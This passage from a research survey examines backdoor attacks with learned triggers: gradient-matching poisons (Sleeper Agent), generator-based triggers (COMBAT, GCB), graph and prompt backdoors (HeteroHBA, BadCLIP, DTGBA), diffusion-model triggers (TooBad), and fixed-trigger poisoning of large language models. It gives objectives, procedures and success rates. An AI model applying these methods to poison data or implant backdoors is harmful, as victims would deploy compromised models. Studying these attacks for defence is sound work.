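Poisoning contributed less than four points of the 94.72% ASR without the penalty, and about 91 points with it, so a high ASR alone does not show that a backdoor succeeded. Shen and colleagues propose correcting for this in text attacks. The correction matters even more here, because an attacker making transferable adversarial examples would use exactly this kind of surrogate, trained on similar data. The penalty also worked on architectures other than that of $\theta_0$, although MobileNetV2 kept a somewhat higher baseline.

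### Matching gradients around a given patch

Unlike COMBAT, which learns the trigger inserter, *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) uses a surrogate to learn the poison. Its fixed-rule inserter adds a small coloured patch that the attacker chooses beforehand. The patch never appears in the training data. Instead, the attacker adds faint learned perturbations to correctly labelled target-class images, and these make a model trained on them respond to the patch.

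Suppose the attacker wants dogs with the patch $p$ to become "cat". The attacker may perturb $M$ cat images, adding $\delta_i$ to image $x_i$, with no pixel value changing by more than 16 steps. The ideal perturbations solve a bilevel problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{dogs}} \mathcal{L}(\theta(\delta); x + p, y_t) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\theta; x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

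Here $\delta_i = 0$ for every image outside the chosen $M$. Solving this exactly would mean differentiating through an entire training run. Souri and colleagues replace it with a condition on single training steps. Let $v_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss on patched dogs with the label "cat", and $v_{\text{train}}$ the average gradient of the ordinary training loss on the perturbed cats with their correct label. The perturbations minimise

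$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{v_{\text{train}} \cdot v_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert v_{\text{train}} \rVert\, \lVert v_{\text{adv}} \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{A}$ is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A training step of size $\alpha$ on the perturbed cats moves the weights by $-\alpha v_{\text{train}}$, which changes the attacker's loss by approximately

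$$-\alpha\, v_{\text{train}} \cdot v_{\text{adv}}$$

If the gradients match, training the victim model to classify cats correctly also lowers the attacker's loss, even though the model never trains on images containing the patch.

In a model with two parameters, let $v_{\text{adv}} = (3, 4)$. A poison gradient of $(4, 3)$ gives a cosine of $24/25$ and $\mathcal{A} = 0.04$, and a step of size 0.01 lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.24. A poison gradient of $(0.4, 0.3)$ gives the same $\mathcal{A}$, but the same step lowers the loss by only 0.024, because matching ignores the gradient's length. Souri and colleagues therefore perturb the target-class images whose training gradients are largest. For language models, *Pick Your Poison* (2026) similarly uses gradients at a reference checkpoint to choose which examples should carry a given trigger.

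On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned and the victim using the same architecture as the surrogate, the ASR was 85.27% for ResNet-18, 72.92% for MobileNetV2 and 75.15% for VGG11. These rates were measured only on patched images from one source class. The ASR fell steadily with fewer poisons, from 72.48% with 250 images to 24.71% with 50. On ImageNet, perturbing 0.05% of the training images gave an ASR of 44% with ResNet-18 and 41% with MobileNetV2.

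The choice of patch hardly affects the attack's performance. Randomly generated patches reached 82.05% on CIFAR-10, within the margin of error of the original patch's result. This helps an attacker who needs to use a particular physical object as the trigger, and it confirms that the attack's strength comes from the learned perturbations.

### Why the surrogate needs retraining

Gradient matching aligns two gradients only at the weights where the attacker computes them. The basic version of Sleeper Agent uses the weights of a surrogate trained on clean data. The victim trains on poisoned data from a random initialization and passes through different weights, where the two gradients may not match.

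Souri and colleagues therefore retrain the surrogate on the current poisoned dataset at regular intervals during the 250 optimisation steps, then continue matching at its new weights. On CIFAR-10, the ASR rose from 63.49% without retraining to 70.66% with two rounds of retraining and 85.27% with four. Eight rounds gave 86.48%, too small a gain to justify the added computation. On ImageNet, two rounds doubled the ASR from 22% to 44%.

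Retraining and image selection contribute about equally. With neither, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 33.95%. Retraining alone raised it to 59.42% and selection alone to 63.49%. During the victim's training, the poison gradients stayed much better aligned with the attacker's gradient when the attacker had used both techniques, which supports the explanation.

COMBAT updates its surrogate after every batch, while Sleeper Agent fully retrains its surrogate on the current poisons after dozens of optimisation steps. Each COMBAT update takes much less compute, but the surrogate is always only partly adjusted to the latest trigger. Sleeper Agent's full retraining is closer to how the victim will be trained.

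The simulation can also extend past the end of training. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a bilevel scheme that simulates both the poisoned training and a later round of machine unlearning, in which the model's owner removes the influence of selected training examples on request. The aim is a backdoor that unlearning erases. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims instead for a backdoor that becomes active only after unlearning. Both schemes imply that a model tested after training needs testing again after its owner honours deletion requests.

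### When the victim's architecture differs

An attacker who releases a dataset rarely knows which architecture the victim will choose. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), which presents an attack on models that label every pixel in an image, assumes that the attacker knows which architectures are widely used for the task and can build a model close to the victim's. If the attacker guesses the wrong architecture, some attacks lose much more effectiveness than others.

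COMBAT often loses little. Huynh and colleagues trained its generator with a ResNet-type surrogate and report these success rates, in percent:

| Dataset | Same architecture | MobileNetV2 | VGG13 | ViT-Small-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.73 | 98.70 | 97.10 | 87.10 |
| ImageNet-10 | 83.78 | 88.22 | 80.89 | 23.11 |
| CelebA | 99.84 | 99.48 | 97.57 | 99.77 |

The exception is the vision transformer on ImageNet-10. Huynh and colleagues suggest that 13,000 training images are too few for a transformer. But poor training doesn't fully explain the drop, because the transformer's accuracy on clean images was higher on ImageNet-10 (81.20%) than on CIFAR-10 (76.92%), where the attack's success rate was 87.10%.

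Sleeper Agent loses much more. Souri and colleagues tested several combinations of surrogates on CIFAR-10, again at 1% poisoning:

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim (%) | MobileNetV2 victim (%) | VGG11 victim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model of the victim's architecture, retrained four times | 85.27 | 72.92 | 75.15 |
| One ResNet-18, retrained four times | – | 29.10 | 31.96 |
| Four models of other architectures, no retraining | 63.11 | 42.40 | 55.28 |
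| Six models, including the victim's architecture, no retraining | 68.46 | 67.28 | 85.37 |

The ASR fell by more than 40 points when the attack used a single surrogate that did not match the victim. Matching gradients on several architectures recovered part of that drop, even without retraining. Transfer also depended on direction. Poisons made on VGG11 reached an ASR of 57.47% on ResNet-18, compared with 31.96% for poisons made on ResNet-18 and tested on VGG11.

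COMBAT and Sleeper Agent probably transfer differently to new architectures because only COMBAT puts its trigger in the poisoned training images. A new architecture can therefore learn the link between COMBAT's trigger and the label directly, whereas Sleeper Agent's images work only if the new architecture's gradients resemble the surrogate's. COMBAT's tests also used five times Sleeper Agent's poisoning rate, so the comparison does not isolate this effect.

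Later tests broadly confirm that both attacks work when the architectures match. At 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues measured success rates of 98.53% for COMBAT and 90.26% for Sleeper Agent. Huynh and colleagues had earlier obtained only 60.90% for Sleeper Agent, but they used a limit of 12 brightness steps and counted success over test images from all classes, a harder task than the single-source attack Sleeper Agent was designed for.

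### Poisoning only the labels

Some attackers, such as hired annotators, see the training images but control only their labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) describes and reproduces FLIP, which handles this case with a fixed trigger. The attacker trains surrogate models on an ordinary backdoored dataset, records how their weights change, and searches for labels for the clean images that would make a new model's weights change in the same way. Changing 3% of CIFAR-10's labels made a model misclassify 99.7% of triggered images from one class.

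Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also learn the trigger in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*. Their method, GCB, looks for a variation that some training images already have, such as a colour cast. The attacker relabels the images that show it most strongly, and later adds it to other images to activate the backdoor.

Three networks find the variation. A generator $G$ takes an image $x$, its label $y$ and a switch $c$, which is 1 for "triggered" and 0 for "not triggered". A discriminator $D$ tries to tell the generator's output from real images. A recognition network $Q$ tries to read the switch back from the output. They train on

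$$\min_{G,Q}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D(G(x,c,y),y))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c \mid G(x,c,y),y)\big]$$

The discriminator terms keep the output close to real images, so the trigger resembles something already in the dataset. The last term makes triggered and untriggered outputs easy to tell apart, so a victim can learn the difference from few examples. Giving all three networks the true label encourages variation within each class, such as a change in colour, rather than a change from one class to another.

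The attacker then runs $Q$ on the real training images outside the target class and relabels those with the highest scores for $c = 1$. Xu and colleagues give a simple bound on the result. Let $e$ be the share of such images that the victim fails to assign to the target label, and $d$ the total variation distance between them and the generated triggered images, which is the largest difference in probability that the two groups give to any event. Then

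$$\text{ASR} \geq 1 - e - d$$

If the victim misses 2% of the naturally triggered images and the distance $d$ is 0.05, the attack succeeds at least 93% of the time. The bound guarantees a high success rate only when both the miss rate and $d$ are small, and the training does not ensure a small $d$.

On CIFAR-10, relabelling 1% of the images outside the target class gave an ASR of 100%, and relabelling 0.1%, or 45 images, still gave 98.5%. The attack was less effective on CIFAR-100, where the ASR was 96.7% at the 1% rate and 45.9% at the 0.1% rate. When the attacker could see only a tenth of the training set, GCB reached an ASR of 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100.

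Here too, the generator can use adversarial noise as a shortcut. When Xu and colleagues removed the discriminator and only limited the size of the change, the ASR at 1% poisoning dropped from 100% to 8.97%. The generator had apparently found noise that $Q$ could recognize but that the victim model did not learn from.

GCB uses no surrogate classifier, so the attacker does not have to match the victim's architecture. Xu and colleagues tested it on four architectures, and its ASR was above 90% for each of them on every dataset. In their comparison, FLIP worked when the victim resembled its surrogate but reached only 3.4% on a vision transformer, where GCB reached 100%. Dey and Islam, however, cite FLIP's original paper as showing that the architectures need not match. The disagreement may come from the task, since Xu and colleagues made FLIP redirect all classes to one label, while the 99.7%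 result is for a single source class and a surrogate with the victim's own architecture.

To use the backdoor, the attacker must give GCB's generator the true label of each image it alters, which is a practical drawback. Xu and colleagues did not test the generator with guessed labels. GCB also fits the idea of a learned trigger only loosely, because the trigger's form comes from the loss of $Q$ and does not depend on a model of the victim.

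### Which results count as data poisoning

An experiment tests data poisoning if the attacker finishes the dataset before a separate model trains on it from scratch. COMBAT, Sleeper Agent and GCB meet this condition, but the published versions of LWS, the input-aware attack and LIRA do not.

The qualifying results assume different amounts of access. COMBAT trains its generator on the full dataset and alters half of one class in its main tests, which fits an attacker who sells or publishes a whole dataset. Sleeper Agent also trains its surrogate on the full dataset but alters far fewer images. Neither method's main results apply to an outsider who adds a few images to a web crawl. For an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture, the relevant figures are the transfer success rates, which are about 30% to 60% in most cases for Sleeper Agent and usually above 80% for COMBAT.

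The drop in attack success from using a surrogate instead of the victim itself is much less clear than the drop from guessing the victim's architecture wrong. COMBAT's 97.73% on CIFAR-10 is only slightly below LIRA's 100%, but LIRA's attacker also changes labels, which makes the task easier.

Learning a trigger this way takes substantial computation. Souri and colleagues train each CIFAR-10 surrogate for 40 passes through the data. With four retraining rounds, one surrogate takes 200 passes, compared with 80 for the victim, and an ensemble of four takes 800. Xu and colleagues needed at most two hours on one data-centre graphics card for GCB. Yang and colleagues timed several attacks that rely on surrogates or heavy optimisation, including COMBAT and Sleeper Agent. These generally took between $10^3$ and $10^5$ seconds (about 17 minutes to 28 hours). On 100 classes of ImageNet, COMBAT took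 at least $10^5$ seconds, while adding a fixed pattern to the same images took less than a tenth of a second.

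## Learned triggers for graphs, prompts and generative models

Besides words and pixels, a learned trigger can be a new node with its own connections in a graph, or a shift in the random noise from which an image generator starts. The part of the model that the attacker trains also varies, from all the weights to a prompt of a few thousand numbers.

### Fake nodes in a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and a graph neural network classifies a node from its own features and those of its neighbours. *HeteroHBA* attacks graph neural networks for heterogeneous graphs, which contain several types of node. One of its test graphs, DBLP, has nodes for authors, papers, terms and conferences, and the victim model assigns each author to one of three research areas. To activate the backdoor, the attacker attaches fake papers to an author. The inserter sets each fake paper's features and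 connections.

A small network computes the fake paper's features from those of the author under attack, so different authors get different fake papers. The inserter then rescales the features to match the mean and standard deviation of real papers. A second network scores possible connections and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The attacker sets the number of connections at the 90th percentile for real nodes, because a fake node with far more would stand out. Picking the top candidates has no useful gradient, so the attack uses a variant of the Gumbel method LWS uses to choose words.

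Like image generators, this generator can collapse to one pattern. HeteroHBA therefore randomly blocks some connections during training and adds a diversity loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$, which penalises fake nodes whose connections overlap too much.

Let $G$ be the clean graph, $P$ the nodes that the attacker poisons, and $G_\phi$ the graph with triggers attached to $P$. In the lower level, a surrogate with parameters $\theta$ minimises

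$$\sum_{v \notin P} \mathcal{L}(\theta; G, v, y_v) \;+\; \sum_{v \in P} \mathcal{L}(\theta; G_\phi, v, y_t)$$

This loss trains the surrogate on both its ordinary task and the backdoor. In the upper level, the attacker attaches triggers to a wider set of nodes, which gives a graph $\hat{G}_\phi$, and adjusts the generator to minimise

$$\sum_{v} \mathcal{L}(\theta^*(\phi); \hat{G}_\phi, v, y_t) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(\phi)$$

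The upper loss is low only if the triggers also work on nodes outside $P$. In practice, the attacker takes several gradient steps on the surrogate, then one on the generator, and repeats.

The experiments put triggers on 5% of the nodes to be classified. They compare HeteroHBA with HGBA, an earlier attack whose trigger nodes and connection pattern are fixed, and with a variant of HeteroHBA that adds no fake nodes and only learns which existing nodes to connect. Averaged over three target classes, the success rates, in percent, were:

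| Graph | Victim model | HGBA (fixed) | Learned connections only | HeteroHBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | HAN | 15.3 | 30.0 | 99.2 |
| | HGT | 93.5 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| | SimpleHGN | 53.1 | 100 | 97.5 |
| DBLP | HAN | 29.3 | 73.2 | 100 |
| | HGT | 20.5 | 99.2 | 94.3 |
| | SimpleHGN | 53.0 | 99.3 | 100 |
| IMDB | HAN | 3.6 | 42.1 | 88.7 |
| | HGT | 91.7 | 84.0 | 100 |
| | SimpleHGN | 95.7 | 85.0 | 100 |

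HeteroHBA had a higher ASR than HGBA's fixed trigger in 26 of the 27 combinations of graph, model and target class. The exception was one class on ACM with HGT, where HGBA reached 99.6% and HeteroHBA 97.0%. The surrogate was an HGT model, so the results for HAN and SimpleHGN show that the learned triggers transfer to other architectures. HGBA's results were erratic. For one target class on ACM with SimpleHGN, its ASR averaged 41% with a standard deviation of 54 points, so it must have worked in some runs and failed in others.

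These gaps do not measure the value of learning alone, because HeteroHBA can also give its fake nodes any features. On ACM and DBLP, learned connections without fake nodes did about as well or slightly better against HGT and SimpleHGN. The generated features mattered mainly against HAN and on IMDB. A cleaner test would leave the generator untrained, as Zhou and colleagues did with GPT-2 in NURA, but the ablations remove only the feature matching and the selection of candidates.

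Clean accuracy fell by at most four points. The reported rise of 15 to 25 points for SimpleHGN on IMDB is hard to believe, because the unpoisoned model's listed accuracy is 79.1% and a rise of 24.7 points would take it past 100%. Either one of the figures is wrong or they refer to different clean models.

### A trigger trained with a prompt

HeteroHBA trains its trigger against a surrogate model because someone else trains the victim. An attacker who supplies a prompt for a public model can train the trigger against the victim itself.

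CLIP, a widely used image-text model, has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for texts. To classify a photograph, it compares the image's vector with those of texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Prompt learning adapts CLIP to a new task by replacing the words around the class name with trained vectors, while both networks stay frozen. *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) considers a scenario in which a customer gets the learned prompt from a malicious provider.

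BadCLIP's trigger is a single noise pattern $\delta$, which the attacker adds to any image and which changes no pixel value by more than 4 of 255 steps. The prompt, by contrast, depends on the image. A two-layer network with parameters $\theta$ takes the image's features and outputs four vectors of 512 numbers each, which stand in for the words "a photo of a". The trigger therefore shifts both sides of CLIP's comparison, the image features directly and the text features through the prompt. The attacker solves

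$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\; \sum_i \Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta; x_i + \delta, y_t) + \mathcal{L}(\theta; x_i, y_i)\Big], \qquad \max_j |\delta_j| \leq \varepsilon$$

This is the joint objective of Pang and colleagues with a hard limit on the trigger, except that $\theta$ covers only the small prompt network. Training first adjusts $\delta$ alone for three passes through the data, then updates $\delta$ and $\theta$ in the same steps for ten more.

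Bai and colleagues added the first stage because joint training from scratch gave worse results. In the appendix to their preprint, *BadCLIP* (2023), removing the first stage lowered average clean accuracy on the training classes from 79.55% to 78.10%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.52% to 99.64%.

The attack also works on classes the attacker never trained on. Across 11 datasets, the average attack success rate was 99.52% on classes seen in training and 99.02% on unseen ones. On clean images, the backdoored model was about one to two percentage points less accurate than CoCoOp, a prompt-learning method without a backdoor that also computes its prompt from the image.

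When Bai and colleagues replaced the image-dependent prompt with one that stays the same for every image, the ASR stayed at 95.31% on seen classes but was only 2.21% on unseen ones. This suggests that the learned trigger is not just adversarial noise, because noise that fooled CLIP's image network by itself should have kept some of its effect on new classes. The attack's success on unseen classes evidently depends heavily on the image-dependent prompt.

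### Why a small tuned part makes joint training cheap

An attacker who trains only a prompt needs less data. Bai and colleagues used 16 labelled images per class for their attack, BadCLIP. On a ten-class dataset, they compared it with BadEncoder, which retrains CLIP's whole image network. BadCLIP reached an ASR of 98.57% with no additional images, while BadEncoder reached 99.96% with 50,000 additional images but only 17.39% with 1,000.

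Freezing the large networks probably also makes the search more stable. With CLIP frozen, an image with a given trigger always produces the same image features, and only the small prompt network changes. That may be why BadCLIP can update the trigger and the prompt in the same steps, something LIRA avoids.

The computation per step does not shrink in the same way, because the attacker must still send gradients back through the frozen networks to improve $\delta$. If the prompt depends on the image, the attacker must also re-encode every class name for each image, which comes to 500 texts per image when training on half of ImageNet's classes. The attack saves computation by using few examples and few passes, and by not updating the large networks.

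*SABRE-FL* (2025) studies a noise trigger like BadCLIP's in federated prompt learning, where many participants train a shared prompt without pooling their data, and proposes a defence.

### Prompts for graph models

*Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (Xue, Lai and colleagues, 2025) attacks prompts for graph models. The main victim, GraphCLIP, works on graphs whose nodes are texts, such as papers linked by citations. It compares a node and its surroundings with written descriptions of the classes. The prompt is one vector $\mathbf{p}$ that the user adds to every node's features, while GraphCLIP's weights stay frozen. The attacker posts a backdoored prompt on a sharing platform.

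The DTGBA attack uses a two-part trigger. A large language model slightly rewrites the text of the node under attack, and a generator chooses up to three existing texts from a pool and links them to that node. Only the generator is trained, while the language model follows written instructions with its weights frozen.

Generator and prompt form a bilevel problem:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\phi, \mathbf{p}^*) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{similar}} \quad\text{where}\quad \mathbf{p}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{p}}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\mathbf{p}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\phi, \mathbf{p})$$

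The contrast term is meant to separate triggered nodes from clean ones in the model's internal features, since a single vector has little capacity to tell them apart. The similarity term favours links between similar texts, because a common defence cuts links between dissimilar ones. The attacker takes several optimization steps on the prompt with the generator fixed, then several on the generator with the prompt fixed. The lower-level problem has the same form as in HeteroHBA, but its solution is the prompt that the victim will install.

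With five training examples per class and three linked texts, DTGBA reached an ASR of 94.35% on Cora and 93.94% on CiteSeer, two citation graphs. Clean accuracy fell by about two points on each. Three older attacks reached between 58% and 71% and lowered clean accuracy by at least 13 points. The older attacks also learn their triggers, so the result shows an advantage over other learned triggers, not fixed ones. Xue and colleagues also tested the older attacks without control over node features, on which they normally depend.

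Some of the rewritten texts may be adversarial examples, since a separate classifier trained only on clean text assigned the target label to 39% of them on Cora. However, the rewriting contributes little to the attack. Adding it to the learned links improved the ASR by only 1.72% on Cora and 3.36% on CiteSeer.

A small prompt is also easy to overwrite. When Xue and colleagues trained the backdoored prompt further on ten clean examples per class, the ASR fell from 92.88% to 55.72% on Cora and from 95.30% to 49.85% on CiteSeer. The ASR of the older attacks fell much further, to about 16% and 5%. A variant of DTGBA that adds random noise to the prompt during training was more resistant to this further training.

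### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of up to a thousand steps. In a typical backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to the starting noise, which makes the model produce a specific target picture. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of generated pictures that closely match the target.

Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, learn the trigger before any poisoning takes place. They freeze the clean model and look for a trigger that already steers it towards the target. Let $x^*$ be the target picture, $z$ random noise, and $M_\theta(z+\delta, t)$ the partly denoised picture that the clean model has reached at step $t$ when it starts from noise with the trigger $\delta$. The search minimises the average over random $t$ and $z$ of

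$$\big\lVert\, a(t)\,x^* + b(t)\,z - M_\theta(z+\delta, t) \,\big\rVert^2$$

The first two terms give the target picture at the noise level of step $t$. A low loss means the clean model, started from triggered noise, is already on a path towards the target. To hide the trigger, Truong and Le limit each of its values to 0.15 and set at least 80% of them to zero.

The attackers fine-tune the model on poisoned data only after fixing the trigger. This is not joint training, because the trigger never responds to changes in the model. TooBad largely avoids the mismatch that *PASTA* warns of by choosing a trigger that requires very little change to the weights.

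Truong and Le compared three triggers on CIFAR-10. VillanDiffusion uses a picture of a stop sign, and UIBDiffusion uses faint noise optimised on an image classifier. All three attacks insert the backdoor by VillanDiffusion's method, although TooBad spreads its trigger over the whole image instead of a patch. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Poisoning rate | Stop sign (VillanDiffusion) | Trigger learned on a classifier (UIBDiffusion) | TooBad |
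|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| 2% | 1 | 2 | 94 |
| 5% | 38 | 16 | 98 |
| 10% | 96 | 74 | 99 |

TooBad has a very large advantage at low poisoning rates but almost none at 10%, where images produced with the stop sign trigger had a slightly higher structural similarity to the target (0.986 against 0.961). UIBDiffusion's trigger did worse than the stop sign at 5% and 10%, so a trigger learned on an unsuitable model can be worse than a fixed one, at least when the learned trigger must also be faint.

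The stop sign may be a weak baseline. Truong and Le began their work after noticing that some arbitrary pictures make much better triggers than others, and they mention that a picture of glasses may do far better than a stop sign. A comparison with the best of several fixed pictures would show how much of the gain requires optimisation.

TooBad is also fast. The trigger search takes about five minutes, and 50 passes of fine-tuning take about two hours. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack came close to full success within three to five passes. The other two attacks needed 30 to 50 passes at a 10% rate to get near the same level. Five passes take about 12 minutes, so the whole attack takes less than 20 minutes.

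The low poisoning rate matters less in Truong and Le's scenario because the attacker fine-tunes and publishes the model, and so controls all the training data. Someone who could only contribute pictures could not carry out the attack in this form, which also changes how training adds noise to the poisoned examples.

In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Li, Ma and Cheng (2024) alternate between training a trigger generator and training the diffusion model. To train the generator, they hold the model fixed, run the whole denoising process from triggered noise, and adjust the generator to bring the final image closer to the target. They then hold the generator fixed and train the model on clean and poisoned examples. This attack appears to optimise triggers directly within the diffusion process, although Truong and Le describe the later TooBad as the first to do so.

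This is fully joint training. It uses a lot of memory because the gradient depends on every intermediate picture, so Li and colleagues use a faster sampling method with fewer steps. For models that fill in missing parts of a photograph, their generator computes a separate faint trigger for each photograph and leaves the missing region untouched. Truong and Le did not include this attack in their comparison, so it is unclear whether updating the trigger during training would improve on TooBad's single search.

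### Large language models

The best-known recent results on large language models use fixed triggers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger string chosen in advance, then gibberish. Backdoored models produced gibberish whenever their input contained the trigger.

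The attack by Souly and colleagues worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size and failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Larger models trained on more clean text but did not need more poisoned documents. The pattern was the same when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. They varied the number, density and order of the poisoned examples but did not optimise the trigger, so the 250 figure applies to fixed strings.

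Other recent work also treats the trigger as given. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) formally defines an attack in which the attacker chooses the trigger and the function that inserts it before training the model. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists words, phrases, sentence structures, writing styles and paraphrases by a particular model as triggers for language models. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) mentions learnable triggers in its review of attacks on vision models but not in its review of attacks on language models.

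Some attackers optimise triggers for large models, usually before they poison any data. In *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) used a frozen surrogate to do this for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a prompt-tuning attack in which the attacker finishes the trigger first, then ties it to the prompt.

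An attack with a bilevel formula may still train the trigger and the network one after the other. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), which targets the image networks of large vision-language models, presents the two as adapting to each other, but its procedure optimises the trigger on a frozen network, then freezes the trigger and trains the network.

The trainable embedding in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* comes closest to joint training at this scale, but it is the same for every input, whereas LWS computes a trigger from each text.

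*BadLLM-TG*, a defense method, is a closer equivalent. It uses a large language model to rewrite clean texts and rewards rewrites that make a backdoored classifier predict the target label. It uses this reward to revise the language model's instructions rather than its weights, and the classifier stays fixed.

None of these works jointly trains a large language model and an inserter that adapts the trigger to each text. Someone may have done this unnoticed, and a company that fine-tunes models for others would have the necessary access. But these works provide no basis for estimating how well such an attack would work, or whether it would need fewer poisoned examples than an attack that uses a fixed phrase.

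## Attack success of learned and fixed triggers compared

The measured advantage of learned triggers over fixed ones varies widely. LWS beat its rule-based counterpart by 42 points on film reviews, while LIRA beat WaNet's fixed warp by at most two points with a single target label. The attacks compared differ in more than whether the trigger is learned, so these figures alone don't show why the advantage varies.

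Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TROJANZOO*, ran the most useful controlled tests on images. TrojanZoo is a software platform for running backdoor attacks and defences under common settings. A 2022 revision of the paper added more results. Three of the authors, including Pang, had earlier proposed IMC, the joint attack in the comparison, so they are not neutral.

### Three ways to choose a patch

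In TrojanZoo, the attacker supplies a trained model that a user then builds on. By default, 1% of the training images carry the trigger. For each setting, Pang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models, tested each on 100 pairs of clean and triggered images, and kept the drop in accuracy on clean images below 3%.

Three of the attacks differ mainly in how they choose the patch. BadNets uses a fixed one. TrojanNN keeps the shape and position fixed but adjusts the colours before poisoning begins, so that the patch excites neurons that clean images rarely activate. IMC adjusts the colours and the model's weights together.

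The patches can be partly transparent, which blends them into the image much as Chen and colleagues blended in a whole picture. A white trigger pixel (value 255) changes an image pixel of value 100 to 255 if it is opaque and to 131 if it is 80% transparent.

To isolate the effect of learning, Pang and colleagues compared three versions of one attack, in which the trigger was fixed, optimised beforehand, or optimised jointly with the model. At 90% transparency, joint optimisation raised the success rate by "over 60%" compared with the fixed trigger. This probably means percentage points, because elsewhere they describe a rise from 72.4% to 97.6% as 25.2%. If so, the fixed trigger succeeded less than 40% of the time.

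The separate attacks show how the gap depends on the trigger's visibility and the dataset. Their success rates, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Patch | Fixed (BadNets) | Optimised beforehand (TrojanNN) | Optimised jointly (IMC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3×3, 80% transparent | 72.4 | 91.5 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3×3, 80% transparent | 64.5 | 89.8 | 98.8 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) | 7×7, 80% transparent | 11.4 | 11.6 | 96.6 |
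| CIFAR-10 | 3×3, opaque | 94.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) | 3×3, opaque | 90.0 | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| VGGFace2 (20 faces) | 25×25, opaque | 85.6 | 97.3 | 98.4 |

The 85-point gap on ImageNet is the largest. With ten classes, a success rate of about 11% is close to chance, so the fixed and pre-optimised patches had practically no effect. The attack is also harder on ImageNet because the 7×7 patch covers about 0.1% of a 224×224 image, while a 3×3 patch covers 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image. Of the seven attacks tested on ImageNet, only IMC worked. Latent Backdoor, which trains the model's internal features to respond to the trigger, matched IMC's 100% on CIFAR-10 but reached just 11.4% on ImageNet.

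Joint optimisation also has limits. When the trigger was a single pixel at 30% transparency, the success rate of every attack on ImageNet, including IMC, fell to about 10%. On CIFAR-10, one opaque pixel was enough for IMC to reach 99.7%.

With opaque patches, the fixed trigger trails IMC by 5 to 13 points, and the pre-optimised trigger trails it by 3 points or less. Most of IMC's advantage over the fixed trigger in these cases therefore comes from choosing suitable colours, which an attacker can do before training the victim model. The original IMC paper found a similarly small advantage over a pre-optimised trigger, of 2 to 4 points.

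### Where a better fixed rule catches up

Other experiments in TrojanZoo change the conditions around the 3×3, 80% transparent patch on CIFAR-10. All figures are success rates in percent:

| Condition | Fixed (BadNets) | Optimised beforehand (TrojanNN) | Optimised jointly (IMC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 72.4 | 91.5 | 100 |
| Nine pixels scattered at random | 97.6 | 98.5 | 94.5 |
| Backdoored model trained from scratch | 76.9 | 98.9 | 100 |
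| Triggered images shuffled into the dataset | 59.3 | 72.2 | 92.0 |
| User retrains only the final classifier | 72.3 | 89.6 | 99.9 |
| User fine-tunes the whole model | 30.4 | 27.1 | 88.7 |

By default, the fixed trigger trails IMC by 28 points. Scattering its nine pixels raises its attack success by 25 points and puts it three points ahead of the scattered version of IMC. An attacker needs no gradients to scatter pixels, so much of IMC's apparent advantage on CIFAR-10 comes from comparing it with a poorly designed fixed trigger.

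Pang and colleagues suggest that removing the square shape gives the attacks a larger space to optimise over, but this cannot explain why BadNets improved, since BadNets doesn't optimise its trigger. IMC's decline is also odd, because its search could in principle have found patterns as good as the fixed ones. Its optimiser may have stopped at a local minimum, which is a risk of any alternating search.

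The comparison also depends on how the attacker trains the model. By default, the attacker retrains a clean model, which lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points for IMC, 1.3 for BadNets and 0.4 for TrojanNN. The 3% limit allowed IMC to reduce accuracy more than the other two. Training from scratch makes the comparison fairer, because all three then lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points. In that setting, IMC's attack success was only 1.1 points higher than TrojanNN's but still 23 points higher than that of the fixed square patch.

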